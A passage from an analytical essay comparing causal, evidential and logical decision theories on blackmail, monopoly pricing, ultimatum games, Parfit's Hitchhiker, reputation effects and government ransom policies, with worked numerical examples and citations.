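| No termites | Letter arrives, and she loses $1,000 | No letter, and she loses nothing |
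| Termites | No letter, and she loses $1,000,000 | Letter arrives, and she loses $1,000,000 |

Under CDT she refuses. The house either already has termites or doesn't, and sending the predictor $1,000 won't change that. Let t be her probability, after reading the letter, that the house has termites. Refusing has an expected cost of 1,000,000t and paying has one of 1,000,000t + 1,000, so refusing is better by $1,000 whatever t is. In Bob's rule, p and q are equal because the harm is equally likely whether or not she pays.

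Under EDT she pays. Since she has received the letter, paying would show that the house is sound, and refusing would show that it has termites. She loses $1,000 conditional on paying and $1,000,000 conditional on refusing, as if p were 0 and q were 1.

The predictor needn't be perfect for EDT to recommend paying. Suppose the rumour had a 10% chance of being true before the letter came, and he predicts her choice correctly 95% of the time, whatever she chooses and whether or not there are termites. Given the letter, the chance of termites is about 0.6% if she pays and 68% if she refuses. Her expected loss under EDT is then roughly $6,800 if she pays and $679,000 if she refuses, so she pays.

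The objection to paying is that it doesn't save any houses. Suppose 100 homeowners have heard the rumour, ten of them have termites, and the predictor is again perfect. If all of them are payers, he writes to the 90 with sound houses and collects $90,000, while the other ten lose $1,000,000 each without hearing from him. If all of them are refusers, he writes only to the ten with termites and collects nothing. The same ten houses have termites in both cases, so being a payer only adds an average of $900 to each owner's losses.

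The Evidential Blackmail problem of Soares and Fallenstein is an earlier version of the case with even more extreme numbers. The victim is a computer program that trades shares. It assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly sends it the same kind of message and asks for $100 million. A program that follows EDT pays. Since the researcher writes to such a program whenever there is no scandal, it loses $100 million 99.6% of the time and $150 million when there is a scandal, for an average loss of $100.2 million. A program that refuses loses $150 million if there is a scandal and nothing if there isn't, for an average loss of $0.6 million.

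Soares and Fallenstein see this as an instance of what David Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news". The standard defence of EDT against this charge is the tickle defence. In the usual example, a gene or lesion causes both a disease and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to require an agent to give up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she will get the disease. But Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows her own mind has already noticed the desire. Once she takes it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about her health, so EDT permits it.

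Soares and Fallenstein maintain that this defence fails in Evidential Blackmail. The letter links the termites to the homeowner's payment rather than to any feeling that comes before it. However carefully she examines her motives, the link holds as long as the forecast matches what she actually does. The defence would do better if the predictor worked only from her motives. Then, once she knew which motives he had seen, a surprising last-minute choice would be evidence that he had made a mistake, not that her house was sound.

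Richard Jeffrey's version of EDT has a similar weakness. Jeffrey required a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best on the assumption that one has finally decided on it. If the predictor forecasts decisions, an agent who has decided to pay can infer that she has no termites and would do better to keep her money, so paying isn't ratifiable. If he forecasts the act itself, including any last-minute slip, paying is ratifiable and refusing isn't. Yudkowsky and Soares say that in some problems neither Jeffrey's requirement nor the tickle defence rescues EDT. A problem with a perfect forecast of the act itself is one example.

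An evidential theorist could instead accept that she should pay, and defend paying. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Since she has received the letter, she may reasonably ask why she should care about the average over homeowners who got no letter. The causal theorist replies that payers with letters do well only because the predictor writes to payers only when their houses are sound, so they were already better off before they opened the envelope. Causal theorists say the same about rich one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, and the reply is no more likely to persuade an evidential theorist here.

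The evidential theorist also has a good answer to the complaint that payers lose more on average, because she agrees that paying is a bad policy. Before any letter arrives, committing herself to refuse is no evidence about termites, and it saves her an expected $900. She would therefore pay up to $900 to bind herself in advance, but if she missed the chance, she would send the predictor his $1,000 when the letter came. Causal theorists are in the same position in Newcomb's problem. They would gladly train themselves beforehand to take one box, but they take both if they haven't. A causal theorist who thinks this is no objection to CDT can't very well use it as an objection to EDT. She does have one advantage in XOR Blackmail, however, because she refuses without having to prepare for the letter.

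## What a causal decision theorist pays a sole seller

In XOR Blackmail, a causal decision theorist keeps her money because paying would have no effect on her house. Paying a sole seller, however, gets the buyer the good. So if Bob is sure that Alice's price, P, is final, he buys her good at any price below his reservation price of $10,000.

He may not be sure. Let r be the chance that Alice would come back with a lower price, L, if he refused. Refusing is then worth r × (10,000 − L), so Bob buys at the first price only if

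10,000 − P > r × (10,000 − L)

When Alice asks $9,000 and might drop to $6,000, Bob buys if r is below 1/4. If she asks $9,999 instead, he buys only if r is below 1/4,000. So Alice can charge nearly the full $10,000 only if Bob is almost certain that she won't lower her price.

Alice has the advantage because she makes the final offer, not because she is the seller. If Bob made the final offer instead, and Alice followed CDT and cared only about money, she would accept any price above the $500 that the good is worth to her.

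### One price for everyone, or a price for each buyer

Many sellers don't know how much each customer would pay. Suppose a seller with no costs faces a large number of potential buyers, whose values for her good are spread evenly from $0 to $10. At a price of p dollars, the proportion willing to buy is (10 − p)/10, so she earns an average of p × (10 − p)/10 dollars per potential buyer. This average is highest at a price of $5, when half of them buy and she earns $2.50 per potential buyer. Someone who values the good at $8 pays $5 and gains $3, because the seller doesn't know that he would have paid $7.99.

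If she knows what the good is worth to each buyer and can charge them different prices, she asks this buyer for nearly $8.

| | Seller's average revenue per buyer | Buyers' average gain | Buyers who go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $5 | $2.50 | $1.25 | Half |
| A price just below each buyer's value | Nearly $5 | Almost nothing | None |

Personalised prices increase the total gains, because people who value the good at less than $5 also get it. The complaint against CDT here is therefore about who receives the gains. Buyers who follow CDT accept the personalised prices and end up with almost none of the gains.

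One buyer's policy of refusing high prices does little to lower the price when there are many buyers. Suppose there are 100 buyers and a single price, and one buyer decides never to pay more than half of what a good is worth to him. Even if the seller knows that one of the 100 has this policy, her best price only falls from $5 to about $4.95. If he values the good at $8, his limit is $4, so he goes without it and misses a gain of about $3, while the other buyers save about five cents each.

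If all 100 buyers had the same policy, the seller's best price would be $2.50, and the buyer who values the good at $8 would gain $5.50 by buying it. But a buyer who values it at $4 would have to turn down a gain of $1.50 to stick to the policy.

A single buyer's policy of refusing high prices can lower the price only if the seller responds to it, and it is much more effective when she sets a price for him alone. If she knows that he values the good at $8 and will refuse to pay more than $4, she charges him nearly $4. If she knows his value but not his policy, she asks for nearly $8, and he refuses and gets nothing.

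### Sellers who cannot hold their price

A monopolist may also have trouble sticking to her own price. In *Durability and Monopoly*, Coase (1972) argued that sellers of durable goods have this problem. His example, which VoxEU recounts, is a single owner of all the land in the United States. The owner would like to sell some of the land at a high price and hold back the rest. But after those sales, she could earn more by selling some of the remaining land at a lower price.

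The same thing happens with the 100 buyers if the good lasts forever and each of them wants only one. After selling at $5 to everyone who values the good at more than that, the seller is left with buyers whose values range from $0 to $5, and her best price for them is $2.50. A buyer who values the good at $6 would gain $1 by paying $5 now and $3.50 by waiting, so he waits if he foresees the cut and isn't in much of a hurry. CDT recommends refusing the $5 price without any special policy, because waiting gets him a lower one.

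Suppose the seller can set a price twice, and that everyone counts a gain in the second period at 90% of its value. By backward induction, her best opening price is about $4.65. Only buyers who value the good at more than about $8.46 buy immediately, so the buyer who values it at $8 waits. The seller then lowers the price to about $4.23. She earns an average of $2.33 per buyer, but would have earned $2.50 if she could have committed to a price of $5.

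The seller earns less if she has more opportunities to cut the price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates the result for 200 periods, with gains discounted by 1% per period. If we scale the figures to values between $0 and $10, the opening price is $1.15 and the seller earns $0.58 per buyer, less than a quarter of what she would earn by committing to a price. Coase conjectured that when a seller can change prices very quickly, the price falls to the competitive level almost at once.

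The buyers' protection depends on the seller's uncertainty about their values. Suppose she knows that Bob values the good at $8, and she alone proposes prices, as many times as she likes. Let M be the most that Bob could ever gain in such a negotiation. If he values a gain next period at 90% of the same gain now, waiting is worth at most 0.9M to him. He therefore accepts any price that leaves him slightly more than 0.9M, and the seller never needs to leave him more than that. So M can't be more than 0.9M, which means M is zero. Bob pays about $8 even though he is free to wait forever.

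A buyer's total value for many goods can be predictable even if his value for each good is not. Whitmeyer (2026), in *More Goods Means More Commitment*, analyses a seller who can offer any bundle of her remaining goods in each period. Suppose there are 100 goods, and each is independently worth either $2 or $10 to the buyer, with equal probability. His total value averages $600 and exceeds $500 more than 99% of the time, so the seller can offer everything together for $500 with little risk of refusal. Whitmeyer proves that as the number of goods grows, revenue per good approaches the average value, here $6, provided that the number grows quickly enough relative to the parties' patience. If patience grows much faster than the number of goods, revenue per good falls towards the lower value of $2.

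Actual sellers seem better able to keep their prices up than Coase's argument implies. The Marginal Revolution post *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026) describes a test by Tabarrok and Tim Groseclose using e-books, which last indefinitely and cost little to copy. They used the prices of public-domain e-books to estimate the cost of supplying one. If Coase's argument were right, the prices of other e-books should have fallen to that level very quickly. Those prices instead started well above it, and sales continued over many periods.

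The two researchers disagree about why. Tabarrok thinks firms can commit themselves not to cut prices, as they commit themselves to many other things. Groseclose prefers a model by Board and Pycia in which disappointed buyers do something else, such as borrowing a library book, and never return. Roughly, the seller then has no reason to cut the price later, because the buyers a lower price would have attracted have already left. Either way, a buyer who follows CDT can't count on a monopolist to give in and cut the price.

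### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game resembles a sole seller's final offer and rules out haggling and waiting. CORE Econ's online textbook chapter *The ultimatum game* describes a version in which a proposer offers a responder some part of $100, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses.

If both players care only about money, the game can be solved by backward induction. The responder accepts any positive amount because it is better than nothing. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest amount possible, such as $1. A responder who follows CDT accepts the dollar. An evidential decision theorist does too, because she has already seen the offer and her answer is no longer evidence about its size.

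People in experiments don't behave like this. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* reports that only 2% of Kenyan farmers would accept 10% of the money, compared with 58% of American students. About half the farmers rejected 30%. Nobody in either group accepted an offer of zero, although rejecting it gained them nothing.

The proposers may still have been selfish. A proposer who offered a farmer 30% would keep 70%, but only about half the time, for an average of 36%. An even split would get him 50% every time. His best offer was 40%, which farmers accepted about nine times out of ten, and 40% was also what the farmers most often offered. The students most often offered 30%, which was the best offer for a selfish proposer to make to other students. CORE Econ warns against treating this as a difference between Kenyans and Americans, because rural Missourians were even more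 likely than the farmers to reject low offers.

Competition between responders makes them much less willing to refuse low offers. In another experiment, a proposer made the same offer to two responders and needed only one of them to accept. The average accepted offer fell from 43% to 26%. A responder who rejects a low offer may only be giving the money to her rival, so rejecting it punishes the proposer much less.

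CDT allows people to care about things other than money, so the rejections don't show that the responders violated it. CORE Econ models a responder who gets satisfaction worth R × (50 − y) from rejecting an offer of y dollars out of 100 when y is below 50. R measures how much she cares about punishing unfairness. She rejects the offer if this satisfaction is greater than y, so the least she will accept is 50R/(1 + R) dollars, which is $25 if R is 1 and $40 if R is 4. If she really has these preferences, CDT requires her to reject anything lower.

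### Refusing at random

A buyer without such preferences might still want a policy that discourages high prices. He could reject every offer that gives him less than a fair share. But if one player thinks a fair share of $10 is $5 and the other honestly thinks it is $4.99, both would get nothing because they disagree by one cent.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a less wasteful principle. An agent should accept a bargain she considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than under the fair bargain. His example is a repeated game in which cooperation would give both players 12 points and a breakdown would give them 8 each. She should refuse an arrangement that gives her 9 and the other player 14, because accepting it would encourage people to offer it. But she can accept one that gives her 10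 and him 11, because he gets less than the 12 he would have had under the fair bargain and so gains nothing by insisting on it.

Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an article on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, turns this principle into a schedule of random refusals. Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair and the proposer offers her q dollars, where q is less than 5. He would keep 10 − q. If she accepts with probability p, his expected gain is p × (10 − q). To prevent him from gaining by being unfair, she needs this to be no more than $5, so p can't be above 5/(10 − q). Arbital suggests going slightly below this limit:

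p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

If he offers $4, she accepts about 83% of the time. His expected payoff is then slightly less than the $5 he would get from a fair offer, and hers is about $3.33. The schedule only has to ensure that he doesn't profit from offering less and that he does a little worse with every further reduction, so their losses can be unequal.

Arbital also gives acceptance rates for human players in a $10 game but doesn't name the source study. The table compares these rates with Yudkowsky's schedule.

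| Offer | How often people accept | Proposer's average gain | How often the schedule accepts | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 83% | $4.99 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 71% | $4.98 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 62% | $4.98 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 55% | $4.97 |

People punish low offers more severely than the schedule specifies. Responders who did well on a test of cognitive reflection were an exception. They accepted 92% of $4 offers, so a proposer would earn an average of $5.52 by offering $4, more than he would get from an even split.

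Arbital applies the same reasoning to a used car worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only interested buyer. The buyer is the stubborn one in Arbital's version, but suppose instead that the seller names a final price. A sale creates a gain of $3,000, so a buyer who thinks they should split it equally regards $6,500 as fair, which would give the seller a gain of $1,500. At $7,500 she would gain $2,500, so to keep her expected gain from exceeding $1,500, he must accept with a probability of at most 1,500/2,500, or 0.6. Raising this to the power of 1.01 gives about 0.597.

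| Price | Chance that he buys | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Expected gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,500 | 1 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 |
| $7,000 | 0.748 | $1,496 | $748 | $756 |
| $7,500 | 0.597 | $1,492 | $298 | $1,209 |
| $7,999 | 0.497 | $1,490 | $0.50 | $1,510 |

A seller who knows that the buyer follows this schedule does best by asking for $6,500. If she knows that he follows CDT, she does best by asking for $7,999, which he pays.

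However, CDT won't recommend following the schedule once the seller has named her price. At $7,500, buying would gain him $500 for certain, while following the schedule gives him an expected $298. If he rolls a die and the result is to refuse, refusing would forgo the $500 and could no longer affect the price. He might choose the schedule beforehand if he could bind himself to it and the seller would find out.

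The refusals must also cost the seller money. Yudkowsky noted that an agent must take account of the other side's alternatives. Suppose another customer will pay the seller $6,000 if the first buyer refuses, but the first buyer still regards $6,500 as fair. The seller then gains at least $1,000 whether or not he buys. To keep her from gaining more on average by asking $7,500 than by asking $6,500, he must now accept the higher price no more than a third of the time.

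A more serious difficulty is that the seller may not know which kind of buyer she has met. Suppose that 99 buyers out of 100 follow the schedule and one compliant buyer will pay anything below $8,000. Asking for $7,999 then gives her an expected gain of about $1,505, slightly more than the $1,500 she gets from a fair price. If the other buyers refused more often, using an exponent of 2 instead of 1.01, they would accept $7,999 only a quarter of the time, and about a third of all buyers would have to be compliant before asking that price gained her more than asking the fair one. But honest disagreements would then cost everyone more.

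Arbital therefore doesn't treat the schedule as a theorem. It says that logical decision theories, which include functional decision theory, have no formal solution for games between two of their followers. The informal proposal is meant to avoid a contest over who commits first. Against a seller who follows CDT, a buyer who follows a logical decision theory could do much better than an even split. If the seller knew for certain that he would refuse any price above $5,001, she would sell him the car for $5,001. People can thus use a policy of refusal to exploit others as well as to resist exploitation.

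### Disagreements about a fair price

The schedule starts from a fair price, which Yudkowsky assumed and called "magical". Arbital's example is the Shapley value, a standard rule for sharing joint gains, which for two people means an equal split. But splitting the money equally may not benefit both people equally. An extra $1,000 may matter much more to a poor seller than to a rich buyer, and decision theory's utility scales give no way to compare the two benefits. For instance, doubling all of an agent's utilities doesn't change any of her choices.

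A buyer also has to know what the car is worth to the seller. If she convinces him that she values it at $7,000, he will calculate a fair price of $7,500 and pay it without rolling a die. The schedule removes the advantage of making unfair demands, but the seller can still gain by lying about how much she values the car. According to Arbital, Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid waste and remove every incentive to lie about one's preferences. Yudkowsky responded to this result by accepting some waste to keep people honest about what they consider fair.

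The waste can be large. Suppose the seller sincerely believes the fair price is $7,500, perhaps because she spent months restoring the car, and the buyer just as sincerely believes it is $6,500. If she asks for $7,500, the sale falls through about 40% of the time, and they lose an average of $1,209 of the $3,000.

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong suggested giving each party the amount that the *other* party considers fair. The buyer thinks the seller deserves a gain of $1,500, and the seller thinks the buyer deserves a gain of $500. Both would get these gains if the buyer paid $7,500 and the seller destroyed $1,000 of it. Both would do better than under random refusal, which gives the seller an expected gain of $1,492 and the buyer $298.

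But Armstrong's solution gives the seller no reason to be generous, since her opinion of what the buyer deserves affects only his gain. A commenter objected that a slightly spiteful seller would say the buyer deserved nothing. Under Yudkowsky's approach, she would lose a little by doing this. *Cooperative Oracles*, which formalizes Yudkowsky's idea, lets each player have their own set of outcomes they regard as fair, so it doesn't settle whose view of fairness is right.

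DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that a shared view would emerge. He sees no strong reason to expect even very capable AI systems to settle on the same fair demands when they negotiate. He considers the existing proposals for handling incompatible demands promising, but thinks they have problems with incentives and with making commitments credible. The car example illustrates both problems, because a buyer who would rather not refuse has to convince the seller that he will refuse, and she has to be the only one whose price depends on his refusing.

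### Insulting offers

Some people would refuse a very high price because accepting it would be degrading. *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting Profitable but Insulting Offers* (Athanasiou, London and Zollman 2015) gives the example of a plumber who normally charges $50 an hour. He has no work today and would otherwise watch television, which he doesn't enjoy. He would privately accept $25. His wealthy neighbour, who knows about his empty day, offers him $6 an hour for a six-hour job and tells him to take it or leave it.

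Athanasiou and colleagues contrast two conceptions of dignity. On a "Hobbesian" conception, a person's worth depends on what he can do for or against other people, so an offer of $6 is just a poor price. On a "Kantian" conception, his worth is above any price. In their model, a Kantian accepts an unequal division up to a certain point. Beyond it, she believes the proposer is treating her with disrespect, and she refuses even though she would profit from accepting.

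A plumber who follows CDT can refuse the neighbour's offer if he thinks that accepting would degrade him and that this would be worse than a wasted day, because refusing then has the better effects. He doesn't need to believe that the neighbour will raise the offer. A buyer whose policy is to refuse at random has no such reason once he hears the price, because the policy's only purpose was to influence the price.

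The Kantian can still profit from her attitude, since people who expect her to reject insulting offers will make better ones. A Hobbesian would like the same advantage, but he can't get it in a single encounter just by deciding to think like a Kantian, because once he has received the offer, his own values favour taking the money. He benefits only if there are enough real Kantians that the proposer might mistake him for one, much as a bluffing blackmailer benefits from blackmailers who aren't bluffing. Athanasiou and colleagues therefore argue that Hobbesians have reasons to encourage Kantian attitudes in others, and even to support laws that reflect them.

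Dignity protects a buyer less than Yudkowsky's schedule would. Suppose the car buyer would feel insulted only if he kept less than $300 of the $3,000 gain. A seller who knows this will charge $7,700, and he will buy. The schedule would have brought the price down to $6,500 if she had believed he would follow it. On the other hand, the buyer with dignity doesn't have to turn down any price he finds acceptable, so none of the gain is lost.

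This protection may be weakest for the people who need it most. Athanasiou and colleagues allow that a Kantian in desperate circumstances might accept an insulting offer, although they aren't sure she should. The traveller dying of thirst may well feel insulted when the water seller asks for $9,000, but he would probably pay.

### Parfit's Hitchhiker

CDT has the opposite problem in another desert case, where a traveller who follows it can't buy a rescue even at a very low price. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes someone stranded and about to die when a driver stops. Both are entirely selfish. The driver, who is extremely good at detecting lies, offers to take the traveller into town if she can honestly say that she will then give him $1,000 from a cash machine.

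A causal decision theorist won't pay once she is in town, because giving the driver $1,000 then would only make her poorer. She can work this out in the desert, so she can't honestly say that she will pay. The driver sees that she is lying and leaves her to die. The ride costs a tiny fraction of what her life is worth to her, and she would gladly pay in advance, but she has no money with her. She would also be safe if she could sign a contract that the driver was willing to enforce.

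An evidential decision theorist dies too, because the driver predicts that she wouldn't pay. Once in town, she would already know that she had survived, so paying would give her no further good news. An agent who follows a logical decision theory pays, because the driver's forecast depended on what her decision procedure would do in town, and she chooses as if she were settling both the forecast and the payment. The driver isn't trying to trick anyone with his forecast, unlike the seller in the Adversarial Offer, who uses predictions to sell a causal decision theorist a bad bargain.

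We can calculate how much a policy of paying is worth. Suppose the traveller counts her death as a loss of $1,000,000, and the driver correctly recognises 99% of payers and 99% of non-payers. If she will pay a fare of f dollars, she has a 99% chance of a rescue that leaves her 1,000,000 − f better off. If she won't pay, she has a 1% chance of a free ride, which is worth $10,000. Paying is the better policy when

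0.99 × (1,000,000 − f) > 10,000

which is true for any fare below about $989,900. At a fare of $1,000, a policy of paying is worth about $989,000 and a policy of not paying is worth $10,000.

The $1,000 ride would be worth paying for even if the driver's accuracy were only slightly above 50%. But the highest worthwhile fare depends heavily on his accuracy. It would be about $889,000 if he were right 90% of the time and only about $333,000 if he were right 60% of the time, because a less accurate driver would give free rides to more non-payers.

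A driver who knows that the traveller has this policy can therefore ask for $980,000 instead of $1,000, and if the fare is fixed, she should still be someone who pays it. A causal decision theorist with a suitcase of cash is in much the same position, since she would hand over $980,000 in the desert for the same ride. Logical decision theories let the traveller buy the rescue on credit, but this also gives drivers a reason to overcharge her. No driver will overcharge a causal decision theorist who has no cash, because he expects to get nothing from her.

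She could do better with a policy of paying only reasonable fares, if the driver recognises it and sets his fare accordingly. If he would rather have $5,000 than nothing, and he can see that she won't pay more than that, he asks for $5,000. But if he asks everyone for the same fare and it is above her limit, she will refuse the ride and die.

If the drive costs the driver almost nothing, an equal split of the gains makes $500,000 the fair price, although most people would call that gouging. If he asks for $900,000, then under Yudkowsky's schedule she refuses about 45% of the time, and each refusal leaves her in the desert.

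## Refusing through reputation, commitment and pride

A causal decision theorist will refuse a demand if refusing has good effects, such as discouraging the next threatener. He will also prepare himself to refuse if the preparation has good effects. But he won't refuse merely because a policy of refusing would have served him well.

### Reputation

In the button case, nobody else was watching and Alice and Bob would never meet again. Suppose instead that Bob receives $10,000 every year, and that each year a different person with a button may demand $1,000. Each of them knows how Bob responded to earlier demands. For simplicity, each uses a timer, so a refusal always costs Bob everything he has that year.

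Paying leaves him with $9,000 this year and refusing leaves him with nothing, so refusing is worthwhile only if it averts more than nine later demands of $1,000. He must also care enough about the future. If refusing averted one demand every year forever, but he valued each year's money at less than 90% of the previous year's, the savings would still be worth less than $9,000 to him now.

A few threateners may also test him again. Suppose a refusal lowers the yearly chance of a demand from 0.8 to 0.05, but he has to refuse those rare demands to keep his reputation. His expected loss falls from $800 a year to $500, so he needs more than 30 years to recover the $9,000.

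Refusing a doubtful threat costs much less. If Bob thinks there is only a 20% chance that a threatener will press the button, refusing has an expected cost of $2,000. That is $1,000 more than paying, so refusing must prevent just over one later demand to be worthwhile. But refusing a likely bluffer gives other people less evidence of how he would respond to a serious threat.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that this effect on later threateners may explain why many people feel strongly that they shouldn't give in. Someone who pays may lose much more than the threatener demanded. A reputation for making deals doesn't have this drawback, because it attracts people with something to sell rather than people who make threats.

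Threateners can build reputations too. Carrying out her threat costs Alice $500 but makes her next threat more credible. She comes out ahead if it persuades even one later victim to pay her $1,000, whereas Bob comes out ahead only if refusing averts more than nine demands. Being known as an extortionist may lose her some trading partners, but in this example a reputation still costs her far less than it costs him.

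### The chain-store paradox

Refusing might seem easier for Bob to justify if he knew how many demands were coming. Suppose he will face 20. Paying them all costs him $20,000, while refusing the first costs him $10,000 and might get him 19 peaceful years.

But when the 20th threatener arrives, Bob has no future threateners to deter, so he pays. The 19th threatener can work out that Bob will pay next year whatever happens now. Refusing this year would therefore achieve nothing, so Bob pays him too. The same reasoning applies to the 18th, and so on back to the first, so all 20 make their demands and Bob pays them all.

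This is a version of Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox of 1978. In Selten's example, a store has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential rival in each. If a rival opens a shop, the branch can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. The store would like to fight the first rival to warn the others, but backward induction implies that every rival enters and the store never fights. Selten called this a paradox because he expected people who understood the argument to ignore it.

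*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) made the store's warning credible again by supposing that rivals slightly suspect its owner of enjoying price wars or having unusually low costs. In the paper's example, rivals initially see a 10% chance that the store is "strong" in this sense and would fight anyone who entered. A rival would gain as much from sharing the market as he would lose in a price war, so he enters only if he thinks a war is less than 50% likely.

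The suspicion needed to keep a rival out halves with each further rival still to come.

| Rivals left, including this one | He stays out if his suspicion is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 6.25% |
| 10 | about 0.1% |

If rivals think there is a 10% chance that the store is strong, they all stay out until only three are left. While more than four are left, an ordinary store would fight anyone who entered, because sharing the market would reveal that it was ordinary, and all the others would then enter. Near the end it has less to protect, so if the fourth-last rival entered, it would fight him with a probability of only 7/9, which is still enough to keep him out. The third-last rival does enter, and an ordinary store then fights him with a probability of one third. Out of 100 stores, all 10 strong ones and 30 of the 90 ordinary ones would fight, so a rival who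 sees a price war at this point raises his suspicion from 10% to 25%.

Even a suspicion of one in 1,000 keeps rivals out while more than ten remain. Milgrom and Roberts similarly found in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982) that a firm facing several potential rivals may rationally fight the early ones at a loss, because the reputation this earns deters the rest.

Bob is like the store, except that he refuses instead of starting a price war. His situation is less favourable, because being left alone saves him only $1,000 and a refusal costs him $9,000. The main version of the model assumes that the store gains more from being left alone than it would lose in a price war. But Kreps and Wilson explain that the result holds without this assumption if enough rivals are still to come, although the last few rounds become more complicated. It also holds if one rival keeps returning,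 so Bob could build a reputation with Alice alone.

An ordinary Bob who follows CDT may thus refuse the early threats, because paying would reveal that he is someone who pays. This works only if the threateners suspect that he isn't an ordinary causal decision theorist who cares only about money. He benefits from there being people who really would rather be ruined than pay, just as the 88 bluffing Alices benefited from the 12 who weren't bluffing.

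The doubt can be very slight. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that reputation can deter rivals even if they all know the store is ordinary, as long as they aren't sure that the other rivals know it. Each then fears that the store will fight him to deter the others.

Bob does worse if he is also unsure about Alice. Kreps and Wilson also considered a rival who might enjoy entering even if it led to a price war. Both sides then have a reputation to protect, and they may fight for a long time even when each is almost certainly ordinary. Each has a small chance of giving in every round, because fighting hurts them but giving in means losing all the later rounds. If Bob and a returning Alice were in this position, he might be ruined several times before one of them gave up.

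### Binding oneself to refuse

Bob can also arrange in advance to be unable to pay. Suppose that over a single year, a known payer has a 0.8 probability of being threatened, a committed refuser has a 0.05 probability, and every refused threat is carried out. The payer's expected loss is 0.8 × $1,000 = $800, and the refuser's is 0.05 × $10,000 = $500. So if Bob expects to be a known payer otherwise, then under CDT he should buy a binding device at any price below $300.

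The value of the device depends heavily on these figures. If people would still threaten a committed refuser more than 8% of the time, the device would be worth nothing. If they demanded $5,000 instead of $1,000, a payer would lose $4,000 on average and the device would be worth up to $3,500. The device would replace a likely small loss with an unlikely disaster, so Bob would pay less for it if he disliked risk.

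An evidential decision theorist would buy such devices too. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Followers of either theory take both boxes, so the box that could hold $1,000,000 is usually empty. If they could bind themselves beforehand to leave the $1,000 whenever they saw the million, both would do so, because it would raise their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010.

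The target can also use two of the techniques that Ellsberg listed for threateners, binding oneself and putting up a forfeit. Alice needed a forfeit of only a little over $500 to make her threat believable, but Bob's must be more than $9,000, since otherwise he will give it up and pay her anyway.

He could instead hand control of his money to a trustee, with instructions never to pay a threatener. The trustee must be willing to follow these instructions even while Bob is facing ruin, so a close friend may be a bad choice. A trustee who takes bribes is no better, because once Alice has made her threat, Bob would pay up to $9,000 to be released from the arrangement. If Alice knows that he can buy his release, the arrangement won't deter her.

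A public pledge works like a forfeit. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that someone who has announced that she will never give in would lose credibility by doing so, which makes her refusal easier to believe. For a politician, this loss could easily exceed $9,000. Most private citizens could break such a pledge without anyone caring much.

Bob could also make himself impossible to contact. Alice gains nothing from a demand she knows he can't receive. But if she wrongly thinks he reads his letters, her timer will ruin him without his ever knowing he could have prevented it. He would also miss offers, including a chance to buy something worth $10,000 to him for $6,000. Resolving not to open letters isn't enough, because a causal decision theorist who suspects a letter contains a serious threat will want to read it.

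*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) objects that a CDT agent has to pay to have fewer options. An FDT agent who faces an accurate predictor gets the same benefit without paying, because she treats her decision procedure as if it were already as visible as a public commitment. If the threatener can't predict her, however, she would need a visible commitment device as much as Bob does.

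### Governments that refuse to pay ransoms

The United States has long had a public policy of making no concessions to terrorists who take hostages. Researchers who study kidnapping have some evidence about whether such policies work, but they disagree.

In *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016), Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions. They fitted a model of the number of kidnappings that allows the underlying rate to change abruptly. They estimated that between 2001 and 2013, terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimates were 26% to 57%.

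This supports the idea that paying invites further demands, but the concessions were not made at random. A terrorist group that is growing stronger may both win more concessions and kidnap more people.

Brian Jenkins's review for RAND, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), found little convincing evidence that the policy had deterred anyone. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a New America study by Mellon, Bergen and Sterman, had reached a similar conclusion after examining the cases of 1,185 Westerners kidnapped by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. Citizens of countries that made concessions didn't seem to be kidnapped disproportionately often, but they were much more likely to come home. Jihadist groups freed about 80% of their hostages from continental Europe and about 25% of their American hostages.

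These findings can be reconciled, because concessions may encourage a group to kidnap more foreigners without affecting which foreigners it takes. Kidnappers often seize whoever is available, and may not learn a hostage's nationality until afterwards. A country that refuses to pay then bears all the harm of refusing, while travellers from every country share the benefit. The single buyer who refused high prices in a market of 100 had the same problem.

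A rough calculation shows how much harm refusing can do. Suppose a country would have four citizens kidnapped if it refused to pay ransoms and seven if it paid, an increase of 75%. If 25% of hostages come home when it refuses and 80% when it pays, then three of the four don't come home, compared with 1.4 of the seven. On these numbers, refusing fails to protect the country's own citizens even if it reduces kidnapping as much as Brandt, George and Sandler's estimates suggest. The calculation leaves out what terrorists do with ransom money, which may be the better reason to refuse. It also assumes that the difference in survival is due entirely to the policy.

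### Changing oneself before a prediction

An agent who could rewrite his own decision procedure would have a convenient way to commit himself to refusing. CDT can recommend that he use it, but only against some threateners.

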